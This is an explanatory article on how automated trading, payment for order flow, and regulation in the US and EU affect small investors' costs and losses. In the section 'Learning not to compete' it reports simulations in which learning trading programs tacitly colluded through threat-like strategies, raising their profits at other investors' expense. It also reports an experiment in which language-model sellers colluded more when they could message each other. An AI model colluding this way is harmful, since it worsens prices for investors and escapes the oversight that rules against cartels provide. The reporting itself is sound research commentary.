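Timing also matters because exchanges usually fill orders at the same price in order of arrival. If 1,000 shares are waiting ahead of an investor's order to buy 100, a small sale fills only the orders at the front. The investor's order fills only after heavy selling, often when the price is about to drop. Machines that get in line early trade with more of the small, uninformed orders and fewer of the large, informed ones. Competition can't fully remove this advantage because prices move in fixed steps.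 If market makers could break even on a spread of 1.4 cents but the smallest step is one cent, the spread will be two cents, and the extra 0.6 cents will go mostly to the traders at the front of the line.

Automated traders can profit from people who are in a hurry to trade. A person who sends a market order to buy after a price has jumped pays the spread and may also pay a higher price to an automated trader that bought earlier. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can test how much timing matters there.

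### Reading news and data first

For a few seconds or minutes after a company publishes its annual report, only traders whose software has already read it know what it means. During that time, they have the same advantage as the informed traders in the Glosten and Milgrom example. Some funds also buy data that other investors don't have, such as satellite images of store parking lots, which can reveal sales before the company reports them.

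Suppose a report implies that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and that every 100 shares bought push the price up by $1. A machine that has read the report will not buy until the price reaches $110, because the last shares would earn almost nothing and would raise the price of all the others. If it pays the final price for every share, it makes the most by buying 500 shares at $105. When more machines read the report at the same time, each buys the amount that is best for itself given what the others buy:

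| Machines that have read the report | Shares bought in all | Price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $105.00 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 667 | $106.67 | $2,222 |
| 4 | 800 | $108.00 | $1,600 |
| 9 | 900 | $109.00 | $900 |

The profit comes from the people who sell to automated traders. With one automated trader, sellers give up $5 a share, and with nine they give up $1. In this case, competition returns most of the gain to sellers through a fairer price rather than a narrower spread. The spread may widen for a while, because market makers can't tell which buyers have read the report. Cheaper AI research should increase the number of readers, which fits Grossman and Stiglitz's conclusion that informed traders' advantage shrinks as information gets cheaper.

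An investor who reads the report that evening and buys at $110 loses no money to automated traders, because the lower price was never really available to that investor. The people most at risk are those who happen to sell while automated traders are buying, or who have left a limit order to sell at $101. Small investors also lose if they pay more than $110 because they think the price doesn't yet reflect the news.

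If enough machines read a simple headline equally fast, the firms with the fastest connections collect most of the remaining profit from trading on it. Language models are too slow to compete on speed, but a firm using one could still profit from a detail on page 140 of a report that the faster programs missed, until other firms' models find it too.

### Trading against the crowd

Small investors as a group are often predictable. Research has found that they buy shares that have recently risen or are in the news. An automated trader that can forecast their next trades can profit without estimating what the shares are worth.

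Suppose a popular video draws thousands of people into a $50 share. Their buying lifts the price to $53, and it drifts back to $50 over the following month. A trading program that predicted the rise could buy at $50 and sell to the crowd on the way up. It could then borrow shares, sell them at $53 and buy them back at $50 later. A person who bought at $53 would lose $3 a share, 150 times as much as a two-cent spread. Index funds face a similar problem when other traders buy ahead of changes to an index.

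Competition among automated traders helps small investors when the traders sell to them, but not when they buy ahead of them. If many traders sell as soon as the price rises above $50, it might peak at $51, and the crowd would lose a third as much. But if they compete to buy first, the price rises sooner and people who arrive later pay more.

Programs that plan ahead may also learn to make other traders' mistakes larger. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations of such programs. When an asset's value rose, they bought until the price exceeded that value and then sold, profiting from momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising. The programs did not communicate with each other, and nobody had instructed them to manipulate the price. Their trading increased price swings that ordinary competition would have reduced.

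Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained a simulated "retail herd-follower" on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, rewarding it for following recent price movements. It did worst when prices reversed. This shows how chasing momentum can go wrong, but it does not show who would profit from the losses, because the researchers trained the herd-follower separately from the other simulated traders and the types never traded with each other. The researchers also did only one training run for each set-up and built the trend-chasing into the reward.

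### Learning not to compete

Machines profit less from reading a report when they compete, so they would all do better if each traded less. In the example of the $110 share, two competing machines earn $1,111 each. If each bought only 250 shares, they would hold the price at $105 and earn $1,250 each. But if one kept to 250, the other could buy 375 and make $1,406. People in this position usually need an agreement to stop each other from cheating, and such agreements are illegal in most countries.

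Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs could reach the same outcome without one. In their simulated market, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth in each round and decide how much to trade. The other participants are "noise" traders who trade at random, a market maker that sets the price, and investors who don't follow the news but buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. The paper's examples of this last group include retail traders who study price charts.

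Each informed trader is a program that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each possible trade will eventually earn in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. The program usually picks the trade with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, less and less often as training continues. After each trade, it updates the estimate for that trade:

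new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and ρ sets how much future profits count. If α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, both estimates are 100 and the trade makes a profit of 15, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (15 + 95), or 101.

The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, they learned something close to a threat. Early in training, large trades looked best because the other programs were still choosing at random. Once they had all settled on large trades, prices moved sharply and profits fell. Through occasional experiments, they found that smaller trades earned more after a moderate price move, while large trades still earned the most after a sharp one. A program that traded too heavily would therefore move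 the price sharply and set off a round of heavy trading by the others. With the $110 share, trading too heavily gains $156 once and then loses $139 in each round of heavy trading that follows, so two such rounds more than cancel the gain.

When random trading was heavy, the cautious behavior came from a learning error. Suppose a program's estimated value is 101 for a large trade and 100 for a small one. A run of bad luck turns one large trade into a loss of 50, and the estimate for large trades falls to about 95. The program switches to small trades, and because it updates only the estimates for trades it makes, it may never correct the mistake. After a lucky gain, it would keep making large trades, and later results would bring the estimate back down. Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it affects large trades most because their results vary most. All the programs end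 up trading too little and earn more as a result. The paper calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Either way, the programs earned more than they would have by competing, prices reflected less of what they knew, and trading became more expensive for everyone else. When the programs learned the threat, the extra profit came mainly from investors who ignored the news; when they made the learning error, it came mainly from the random traders. Small investors could belong to either group. Collusion was stronger with fewer informed traders. Goldstein adds that profits rose above the competitive level when random trading was light or heavy, but not when it was moderate.

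Dou and colleagues call their study a qualitative proof of concept, and it can't show how often this happens in real markets. Every program used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes cautious behavior easier to sustain, although they say it isn't essential. Goldstein argues that laboratory results carry over better for programs than for people, because a program can't tell an experiment from a real market. Even so, the simulated market could be too simple. Researchers also can't check real trading records for the effect, since they don't know which firms use which algorithms.

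A firm could also break the pattern by using a better program. The paper argues that this is unlikely because rivals would upgrade too, until nobody earned much. The London races suggest otherwise, because firms there kept paying for more speed even though they would all have been better off if none had.

Others object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that the word means a secret agreement, while the Wharton researchers say the programs had no agreement or intent. The distinction matters legally because courts look for evidence of communication or intent, but an investor who gets a worse price is harmed whether or not anyone planned it.

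*The Limits of AI Trading* (2026), by Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, presents a newer model with much more competition, in which there are large numbers of AI traders, each too small to move the price. These traders have no private information and learn only from prices. The least sophisticated people in the model have some information of their own but ignore what they could learn from the price. The AI traders beat them only when there is little random trading and the people's information is neither very good nor very bad. If their information is very good, the people do better by relying on it, and if it is very bad, prices contain too little for the AI to learn from. The most sophisticated people always beat the AI traders, because they use both their own information and the price.

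The AI traders also end up using the same strategy, and as their number grows, their trading moves prices until each one's profit falls to zero. Competition does return the gain in this case. But many small investors have no useful information, so they are more like the model's random traders than its unsophisticated people, and the random traders lose money to both of the other groups. The model also leaves out AI that reads company reports, so it doesn't cover language-model agents.

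Some early evidence on how such agents behave toward one another comes from a 2025 experiment, described in Aldridge's survey, in which language models acted as sellers in simulated auctions. The models colluded more when they could message each other, and some were more inclined to collude than others.

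## Who gains when brokers sell their customers' orders?

Some market makers, called wholesalers, specialize in small investors' orders because these carry little risk of adverse selection. Wholesalers fill the orders away from the exchanges and often pay retail brokers to send them, a practice called payment for order flow. The customer usually gets a better price than the one quoted on the exchanges, and the wholesaler still makes a profit. Some of that profit comes from people outside the arrangement, and some may come from the customers themselves.

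### From the app to the fill

Suppose Dana taps "buy" for one share in a brokerage app, which sends a market order to her broker. She could tell the broker which exchange to use, but hardly anyone does. At Charles Schwab, one of the largest American brokers, customers chose the destination for seven in every 10,000 orders in S&P 500 shares in April 2026, according to Charles Schwab's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026).

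Her broker's software therefore picks one of a handful of wholesalers, such as Citadel Securities, Virtu or Jane Street. Some brokers split their orders among wholesalers in steady proportions, and others favor the firms that gave their customers good prices in recent months. The wholesaler's computer looks up the best price on any exchange, which American rules require the firm to match or beat, and the firm sells Dana the share directly. No other firm can offer her a lower price on that order. The wholesaler later pays the broker an agreed rate, usually a fixed number of cents per 100 shares or per option contract.

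Price improvement is the gap between Dana's price and the best quoted price. If the best prices on the exchanges are $258.80 for sellers and $258.90 for buyers, and she buys at $258.87, her price improvement is 3 cents, or 30% of the 10-cent spread. At 50% she would pay the midpoint, $258.85, and have no trading cost.

This route is for orders that a wholesaler can fill at once. About half of Schwab's orders in S&P 500 shares that April were limit orders that had to wait for their price.

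### What would Dana have paid on one big exchange?

In the earlier example of a share worth either $99 or $101, a market maker breaks even by selling at $100 plus one cent for each percent of its orders that come from informed traders. Suppose 2% of retail orders and 18% of all other orders come from informed traders, and the two groups send equal numbers of orders. If everyone traded on one exchange, 10% of orders would be informed and the selling price there would be $100.10. Once brokers send the retail orders elsewhere, only the other group's orders remain on the exchange, and the price rises to $100.18.

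A wholesaler now sells to Dana at $100.12. Her broker can truthfully report 6 cents of price improvement, yet she pays 2 cents more than she would have in the pooled market. The wholesaler breaks even at $100.02, so it has a 10-cent margin to share with the broker.

The table follows 100 retail orders and 100 other orders, each for one share.

| | Everyone on one exchange | Wholesaler fills at $100.12 | Wholesalers compete down to $100.02 |
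|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each retail order | 10 cents | 12 cents | 2 cents |
| Cost of each other order | 10 cents | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Retail customers, compared with one exchange | | $2 worse off | $8 better off |
| Other customers, compared with one exchange | | $8 worse off | $8 worse off |
| Left for wholesaler and broker | $0 | $10 | $0 |

In the middle column, $8 of the $10 comes from traders on the exchange. They include hedge funds, but also the pension and index funds that hold ordinary people's savings, so Dana may be paying a little of it a second time.

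Competition could move the market from the middle column to the last one, but only if brokers send orders to whichever wholesaler offers the better price. If a second wholesaler offered to fill at $100.11 and the broker sent it every order, it would earn 9 cents on each. The first would have to offer $100.10 to win the orders back, and the two would keep undercutting each other. Payments to brokers would stop the fall early. If every wholesaler paid 3 cents an order, none could go below $100.05 without losing money, though brokers competing for customers might return the 3 cents through lower commissions.

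The harm to Dana also depends on what share of all orders are retail. Payment for order flow covered 27% of American share volume in 2025, according to a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, as described by Investment Executive. If retail orders were 27% of the total in the example instead of half, a pooled exchange would sell at about $100.14, so Dana would be better off paying $100.12. The other customers would still lose, because their price would rise from $100.14 to $100.18.

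Wholesalers and retail brokers say that price improvement gives customers billions of dollars, according to a researcher in TD Securities' *Quantifying impact of retail off-exchange trading on U.S. equity market spreads*. The researcher thought the system had good and bad aspects. Price improvement is a poor measure of either, because it is measured against an exchange price that the absence of retail orders helped to raise.

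### Sending the same order to six accounts

To find out what customers actually pay, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, opened six accounts at five brokers and sent them the same market orders at the same time. They placed 85,000 orders worth $16 million between December 2021 and June 2022, mostly for about $100 each, in a sample of shares that ranged from very large companies to small and seldom-traded ones. They bought each share and sold it about half an hour later, then subtracted any movement in the midpoint price, which left only the cost of trading. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2024) gave the results for each account in conference slides:

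| Account | Price improvement, as a share of the spread | Payment to broker per 100 shares | Cost of buying and selling $100 of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 9.9 cents | 7 cents |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 18.0 cents | 20 cents |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | none | 23 cents |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 21.5 cents | 31 cents |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | not reported | 44 cents |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | none | 46 cents, plus commission |

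Without price improvement, the cost would have been 62 cents. Every account got better prices than the exchanges quoted, but a customer at the most expensive broker paid more than six times as much as one at the cheapest.

Payments to brokers don't explain why some brokers' customers got better prices than others. TD Ameritrade's customers got 3.4 cents a share more price improvement than Robinhood's, but Robinhood received only about a tenth of a cent a share more in payments. Fidelity and Interactive Brokers Pro both took no payments, yet their customers got very different results. The researchers obtained the routing records for their own trades and found that the gap between TD Ameritrade and Robinhood was just as wide, 22.5 percentage points of the spread, when both brokers sent the order to the same wholesaler. Wholesalers gave different prices for the same trade depending on which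 broker sent it.

The example suggests a reason. If one broker's customers are informed 2% of the time and another's 8% of the time, a wholesaler should charge the second group more. Interactive Brokers attracts professionals, which would fit. Robinhood's customers may be costly for a different reason, because many of them buy the same thing at once. Schwarz and colleagues couldn't see each broker's full order flow, so they looked at all off-exchange trading in the minute around each of their own trades. Their purchases got much worse prices when most other people were buying than when most were selling. The difference was 31 points of the spread, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst brokers. They call this evidence suggestive.

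Some of the difference may also come from weak competition. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, used 150,000 actual trades to compare wholesalers serving the same broker. Some gave persistently worse prices than others, and most brokers didn't move their orders away from them. When a new wholesaler, Jane Street, entered at Robinhood, the existing ones improved their prices, which would have been hard if they were already near break-even. American retail trading therefore lies somewhere between the table's last two columns. Customers can't easily tell where, because public reports on wholesalers' prices combine the customers of all brokers and, at the time of the experiment, left out orders for fewer than 100 shares.

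### Why options pay brokers more

Ernst and Spatt (2022), in *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice*, found that payments are small in shares and large in options on individual companies. Retail share orders got better prices from wholesalers than from exchanges, even when the exchange spread was already at its one-cent minimum and payments therefore can't have widened it. The results for options were less favorable to retail investors. All option trades have to take place on an exchange, but exchanges let a designated market maker fill many small orders ahead of rivals quoting the same price, who may get nothing. A broker can therefore in effect choose the market maker by choosing the exchange.

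In the second quarter of 2025, market makers paid Robinhood 56 cents for each option contract and Schwab 40 cents, according to Global Trading's *Robinhood, Schwab led US$340m retail order flow payment bonanza in May*. If a customer with $5,000 buys 100 shares at $50, Robinhood would receive about 22 cents at the rate in the experiment. If she instead buys 33 option contracts at $150 each, it would receive $18.48. She would also be leaving a market where the average investor earns a return for one where the average trader earns nothing before costs. This conflict of interest seems more serious to me than a slightly worse price on a share, because the broker can design its app to make options easy to find and exciting to trade.

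Moody's counted $3 billion of payments for option orders and $1.4 billion for share orders at 14 large brokers in 2025, Investment Executive reported. Quarterly payments for option orders passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, up 23.6% from the quarter before, according to figures from the trade publication Global Trading that Chmiel (2026) cites in *Remember Robinhood's $65 Million PFOF Fine?* Some brokers depend heavily on this money, which supplied 53.3% of the 2025 revenue of Webull, a trading app.

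### The case for the payments

Payments for orders helped brokers abolish commissions, which matters more for small trades than the price at which they are executed. A $5 commission on a $100 order is 5%, while buying and selling $100 of shares in the most expensive account in the experiment cost less than half a percent. On a $100,000 order the same commission is 0.005%, and the price matters far more. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, found that worse prices had cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million even after counting the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

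Payments also needn't distort a broker's choice of wholesaler. *Payment for Order Flow* (2023), published by the Wharton School, notes that brokers charge every wholesaler the same rate for a given type of order, so a broker gains nothing by choosing one with worse prices. The payment still comes out of money that could have gone to the customer. The two largest firms hold 60% of the market in both shares and options.

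### Two American proposals

In December 2022 the SEC proposed the Order Competition Rule, which would have made wholesalers compete for each order. A wholesaler that wanted to sell to Dana at $100.12 would first have had to put her order in an auction open to other traders. A pension fund selling the same share might have offered it at $100.08. Dana would have saved 4 cents, and the fund would have received 26 cents more than the $99.82 available on the exchange.

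In its *Proposed Rule to Enhance Order Competition*, the SEC estimated that wholesalers gave customers 1.08 basis points less price improvement than competition would produce, or $1.08 on a $10,000 trade. That came to $1.5 billion a year, close to what wholesalers paid brokers for share orders in 2025. If the proposed auctions had returned all of it to customers, wholesalers might have had little left to pay brokers, and some brokers might have brought back commissions.

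The SEC's aim was not to recreate the pooled exchange but to reach the outcome in the table's last column, where retail customers do best and everyone else still pays more. In a passage that Law360 quoted, it accepted that auctions reserved for retail orders would probably get better prices than an exchange that mixes all orders together.

SEC data suggest that the 10-cent margin in the example favors critics of the practice too much. Global Trading's *Who's More Competitive* reports that wholesalers earned $1.67 in spread for every dollar they lost to adverse selection, while market makers on exchanges earned 72 cents. At the wholesalers' ratio, Dana's price in the example would be about $100.03, much better than the pooled $100.10. But real retail and institutional orders may differ less than the example's 2% and 18%, which would bring the pooled price closer to hers.

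The Order Competition Rule never took effect. In June 2025 the SEC, under a new chairman, withdrew it along with other proposals from 2022 and 2023, according to the law site Free Writings (2025). Under the SEC's notice of withdrawal, any further action would need a new proposal.

A year later the SEC proposed to remove one of Dana's existing protections, the trade-through rule (Rule 611). The rule dates from 2005 and stops any trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than the best automated quote on another exchange. If one exchange is selling at $29.99, another can't sell at $30.00 while that offer is still available. This is why $100.18 is the most a wholesaler can charge Dana. The rule covers only each exchange's best quote, and only for standard trading sizes, which have varied with the share price since November 2025.

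In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the SEC argued that the trade-through rule has become costly and unnecessary. In practice, the rule requires brokers to connect to every exchange, however small. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) cites the SEC's estimate that connecting to all 17 costs a broker $5.7 million a year. Without the rule, brokers would still owe customers "best execution", a duty to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available. One participant in the SEC's public discussions compared enforcing that duty to "trying to nail Jello to a wall".

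The SEC expects little change in the average price of retail orders, though it concedes that some could get worse prices. Citadel Securities opposes repeal, as Chmiel (2026) reported in *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. It predicts that more orders would move away from exchanges and that traders would have less reason to post good quotes there. As a large wholesaler, it might receive some of those orders, which makes its opposition somewhat more credible, but it also trades on exchanges and fears competition from new venues for digital versions of shares. If quotes got worse, reported price improvement could rise while customers paid more. A wholesaler that sold at $100.14 against an exchange price of $100.22 would report 8 cents of improvement instead of 6, but Dana would pay 2 cents more.

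The New York Stock Exchange supports repealing the trade-through rule if the SEC also changes related rules, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Rescind Trade-Through Rule Garners Strong Response From Exchanges* (2026). The SEC received about 1,200 comments on the proposal. In October 2026, Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, said the rule would in all likelihood end in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, 2026).

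### Europe's ban, and what replaced the payments

The European Union has prohibited payment for order flow since March 2024, on the grounds that it gives brokers a reason to choose the venue that pays them most over the one that serves the customer best. Dutch regulators had analyzed transaction data from venues that paid for orders and found that these venues consistently gave retail customers worse prices. Only Germany used a temporary exemption, which ended on June 30, 2026.

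On July 22 BaFin, the German financial regulator, published a notice on how it would enforce the ban. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026), in *Germany’s PFOF ban is now fully in force*, describe three arrangements that it rejects:

- A market maker pays the money into the customer's account, and the account passes it to the broker, which cuts its fee by the same amount.
- A broker sends orders through a second firm, which accepts the payment and argues that its own client is a professional.
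- A trading venue owned by the broker's group collects "settlement fees" far above its costs, and the profit flows back to the broker through the group.

BaFin looks at who ends up with the money, regardless of what the parties call the payment. The ban applies even to a broker that passes the whole payment on to its customers. In the example, German law would forbid a broker from collecting 10 cents from the wholesaler and giving it all to Dana, even though that would cut her cost to the break-even 2 cents. Regulators accept this loss to customers because a broker that offers rebates still has a reason to prefer the venues that fund them.

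A broker may still trade with its customers itself, as long as it takes real risk and meets its best-execution duty. Trade Republic, a Berlin neobroker (a low-cost broker that works through an app) with more than 10 million customers, now does this. On July 1 it introduced a system that compares prices across 30 exchanges and fills orders against its own account for a €1 settlement fee (Chmiel 2026, *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*). Customers who want to choose the exchange pay €2. Trade Republic has said that the banned payments made up less than 30% of its revenue. Its rival Scalable Capital sells a subscription for €2.99 a month.

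Trade Republic no longer splits the margin with a wholesaler, but it now earns more when its customers get worse prices, which is the conflict the ban was meant to remove. Its promise to match the best price on any exchange limits this, but a wholesaler filling Dana's order at $100.18 would also be matching the best price. From February 2028, EU rules will require brokers that use a single venue to check each year whether it still gives customers the best result. Flat fees are at least visible, but they cost the smallest investors the most relative to the amount invested. On a €100 purchase, a €1 fee is more than twice the combined cost of buying and selling in the most expensive American account.

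Britain banned the practice more than a decade ago. Thieullent (2026) writes in *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* that the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, is reviewing its stance as part of the priorities for wholesale markets it published in March 2026, but has made no detailed proposals. Thieullent, who runs a trading software company and wants the ban lifted, argues that market makers compete for orders, and that payments encourage them to keep trading the shares of smaller companies, which few other firms want to do.

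### If AI agents place the orders

AI agents could make retail orders better informed. Suppose agents placed a quarter of retail orders and 14% of those were well informed, while the share among other retail orders stayed at 2%. The overall share would rise to 5%, raising the wholesaler's break-even price to $100.05. At a price of $100.12, its margin would shrink from 10 cents to 7. The wholesaler would have to pay brokers less or charge customers more, so people trading without an agent would bear part of the cost of other people's better information.

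Wholesalers could avoid this by charging the two groups different prices, which under full competition would be $100.14 for agents and $100.02 for everyone else. They already charge different prices to different brokers' customers. Robinhood has put AI agents in dedicated accounts, so it at least could identify their orders. As agents improved, their orders would be worth less to a wholesaler, until at 18% they would cost as much to fill as any other order on the exchange.

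Agents could also make retail orders more alike, especially if many of them run on the same few models and read the same news. A wholesaler that receives 50 one-share orders to buy and 50 to sell can match them, buying at $99.88 and selling at $100.12, and make $12. If 90 orders are to buy and only 10 to sell, it makes $2.40 on the ten pairs and has to find 80 more shares. If it buys them on the exchange at $100.18, it loses 6 cents a share, or $4.80, which leaves it with an overall loss of $2.40. It would raise its price to cover this risk, even if the agents knew nothing useful. Fills in the six-account experiment were worse during one-sided trading, which suggests wholesalers already do this.

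Both effects are probably small so far. By July 2026 nearly 100,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents, which held a little over $100 million in total, or about $1,000 each. Global Trading linked that spring's record payments for option orders to the arrival of agents, but Chmiel notes that brokers' public reports don't separate agents' orders from people's. The payments rose by about $192 million in one quarter, nearly twice the total in Robinhood's agent accounts.

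## How much do small investors lose, and how much of it is due to machines?

Small investors lose money in most kinds of trading that researchers have measured, and they did so before computers took over market making. They lose most when they trade often or buy options and futures. Fast market makers seem to have reduced these losses a little, while traders with better data seem to have added to them.

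### Losses on shares in the 1990s

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year. The average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%, which was 6.5 percentage points less than the market. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 in the average account and $19,100 in the most active accounts.

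The average household replaced 75% of its portfolio each year. If trading costs caused all of its 1.5-point shortfall, each dollar of shares it sold and replaced cost about 2 cents. The same amount of trading costs much less now. In the experiment that sent identical orders to six accounts, buying and selling cost between 0.07% and 0.46%, so replacing 75% of a portfolio would cost between 0.05% and 0.35% of its value a year. The 2-cent figure is only a rough guide, because these households favored small companies and shares whose prices swing more than the market. They were also all customers of a single broker.

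Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, had a fuller record: every trade by every investor in Taiwan, for the years 1995 to 1999. Individuals as a group fell short by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions gained 1.5 points. The researchers divided the individuals' loss by cause:

| Cause | Share of the loss | Points a year | Who received the money |
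|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong shares to buy and sell | 27% | 1.0 | Other traders |
| Moving in and out of the market at bad times | 7% | 0.3 | Other traders |
| Commissions | 32% | 1.2 | Brokers |
| Tax on each sale | 34% | 1.3 | The state |

Brokers and the state took about two-thirds of the money that individual investors lost. Even a trading program that forecast prices perfectly could have competed only for the remaining 1.3 percentage points. Virtually all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which execute immediately against someone else's quote.

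### Day trading and borrowed money

Day traders buy and sell the same asset within a day, usually with borrowed money. In *Day trading for a living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2020) followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian share-index futures between 2013 and 2015, a group of 19,646 people according to LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?*. Of those who kept going for at least 300 days, 97% lost money. In a later version, Chague and colleagues found that 1.1% of these traders earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage and 0.5% earned more than a new bank teller.

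The most successful trader averaged $310 a day, but the standard deviation of the daily results was $2,560. If those results followed a bell curve, this trader would have lost money on about 45% of days. Traders also didn't improve with practice.

Chague and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their February 2020 version that individuals can hardly "compete with HFTs" (high-frequency trading firms), but they left that phrase out of the June abstract. Their evidence covers how individuals did and can't show how much of the money went to fast machines.

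The pandemic brought many more people into the same market. Chague and Giovannetti (2025), in *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil*, counted 968,512 individuals who day traded futures between March 11, 2020 and the end of 2023. Together they lost 9.9 billion reais, or about 10,200 reais each, before commissions, fees and taxes. Day traders' combined losses averaged about 217 million reais a month in this period, up from about 63 million a month between the start of 2017 and the pandemic. Doctors lost 34,900 reais on average, hairdressers 5,500 and doormen 2,700, and no occupation made money on average.

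The group lost on 96.4% of trading days. Bad luck would have produced about as many winning days as losing ones, so a small, steady disadvantage on each trade is a better explanation. Since futures are zero-sum before costs, somebody else received the 9.9 billion. Chague and Giovannetti conclude that it went to financial institutions. That is probably close to right, although individuals who hold futures overnight fall outside their sample and may have won a little of it. They attribute the losses to the institutions' better technology, including high-frequency algorithms, but the records would look much the same if skilled human professionals had been on the other side.

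Europeans make similar bets through contracts for difference, in which a customer puts down a small deposit and the broker pays or collects the change in a price. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's market regulator, reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on these contracts, and that average losses per client ranged from €1,600 to €29,000. It then capped the size of the bets at 30 times the deposit for major currencies and 5 times for individual shares, and required brokers to publish the percentage of their customers who lose money.

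Borrowing multiplies the cost of trading as well as the gains and losses. At the 30-to-1 limit for currencies, a customer with a €1,000 deposit can take a €30,000 position. If buying and selling costs 0.02% of the position, each round trip costs €6, and 100 round trips use up 60% of the deposit even if the customer's gains and losses otherwise cancel out. The broker often takes the other side of these contracts, so it may keep the money itself, with no trading firm involved.

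### Options bought before earnings reports

Options cost more when traders expect a share's price to move further, so they become expensive just before a company reports its earnings. *Losing is Optional* (de Silva, So and Smith, 2023) found that small investors tend to buy them then anyway. Its data come from two Nasdaq exchanges that handle about a quarter of American option trading. They cover January 2010 to February 2021 and separate small customers from professionals and market makers. According to MIT Sloan, they include 32,791 earnings announcements.

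A straddle, which combines an option to buy a share with an option to sell it at the same price, shows how the losses arise. It pays out when the share moves in either direction. Suppose a market maker quotes $9 to buy a straddle and $11 to sell it, and the share moves $9.50 on average by expiry. A customer who pays $11 and holds the straddle to expiry gets back $9.50 on average, a loss of 14%. One dollar of the loss comes from the spread and 50 cents from overestimating the move.

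De Silva and colleagues found that straddles did 11% worse around announcements that traders expected to cause a lot of volatility than around quieter ones. At the volatile announcements, buyers lost another 9% of their investment by paying half the bid-ask spread. Many small investors then held on to their options after the news, while straddles lost a further 9% over two weeks relative to those for quieter announcements. These figures can't be added up, because two of them are differences between volatile and quieter announcements. From the positions that small investors held, the researchers estimated losses of 5% to 9% on average and 10% to 14% around the volatile announcements. For comparison, they cite an older study in which Dutch retail investors lost 1.81% a month on options.

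Small investors lost about $3 billion in total, most of which went to market makers, partly as payment for risk. A market maker that has sold options can't protect itself against a sudden jump in the share price, so it charges more when many customers want to buy. In the days before an announcement, the volatility built into option prices (measured as a variance) rose about 40% more for companies whose options small investors bought most heavily than for companies whose options they didn't buy.

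De Silva and colleagues also cite Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2022), who found that option market makers appear to earn substantial profits from small investors' orders. Those investors preferred cheap options that expire within a week, on which the average spread was 12.6% of the price.

The sums at stake have grown since then. At the rates Schwab and Robinhood received in 2025, the record payments to brokers in the second quarter of 2026 imply a volume of between 1.8 and 2.5 billion option contracts.

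### Small investors who did well

Some evidence shows small investors doing well. *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (Welch, 2022) combines the holdings of Robinhood's customers between mid-2018 and mid-2020 into a single portfolio, which earned more than its level of risk would predict. Customers bought more shares when the market crashed in March 2020 and gained from the recovery. A few fashionable holdings, such as cannabis companies, attracted attention, but customers mostly owned heavily traded shares in large companies.

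Welch's portfolio approximates one that gives every household equal weight, so a person with $200 counts as much as a person with $200,000. It reflects the shares people held but leaves out their options and most of the cost of rapid trading. A customer could therefore hold a good selection of shares and still lose money by trading in and out of them. The test period of two years is also short.

Boehmer, Jones and colleagues (2021) found in *Tracking Retail Investor Activity* that the shares small investors buy do better than the ones they sell, by about 0.1% over the following week. The researchers had no account records, so they identified small investors' trades in public data by the fractions of a cent that wholesalers typically add as price improvement.

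The result depends partly on how researchers sort trades into purchases and sales. Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu (2025) repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2021 and found that, with the original method, small investors' trades no longer predicted weekly returns for large companies. When they instead compared each trade with the midpoint of the best quotes, the trades predicted returns more strongly than the original method had suggested.

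According to Columbia Business School, Eric Kelley and Paul Tetlock studied a much larger set of actual orders, worth $2.6 trillion and covering about a third of American self-directed retail trading between 2003 and 2007. They found that net buying by small investors predicted higher returns for one to three months.

These findings are compatible with the losses in Taiwan and at American brokers, because a 0.1% advantage is small next to the cost of a trade. In the six-account experiment, only the cheapest broker's customers paid less than 0.1% to buy and sell, and a customer who bought good shares without selling bad ones would have had only part of that advantage. Most small investors would have had to hold the shares for more than a week to come out ahead. Such comparisons may also give a lightly traded share the same weight as one that people put a hundred times more money into.

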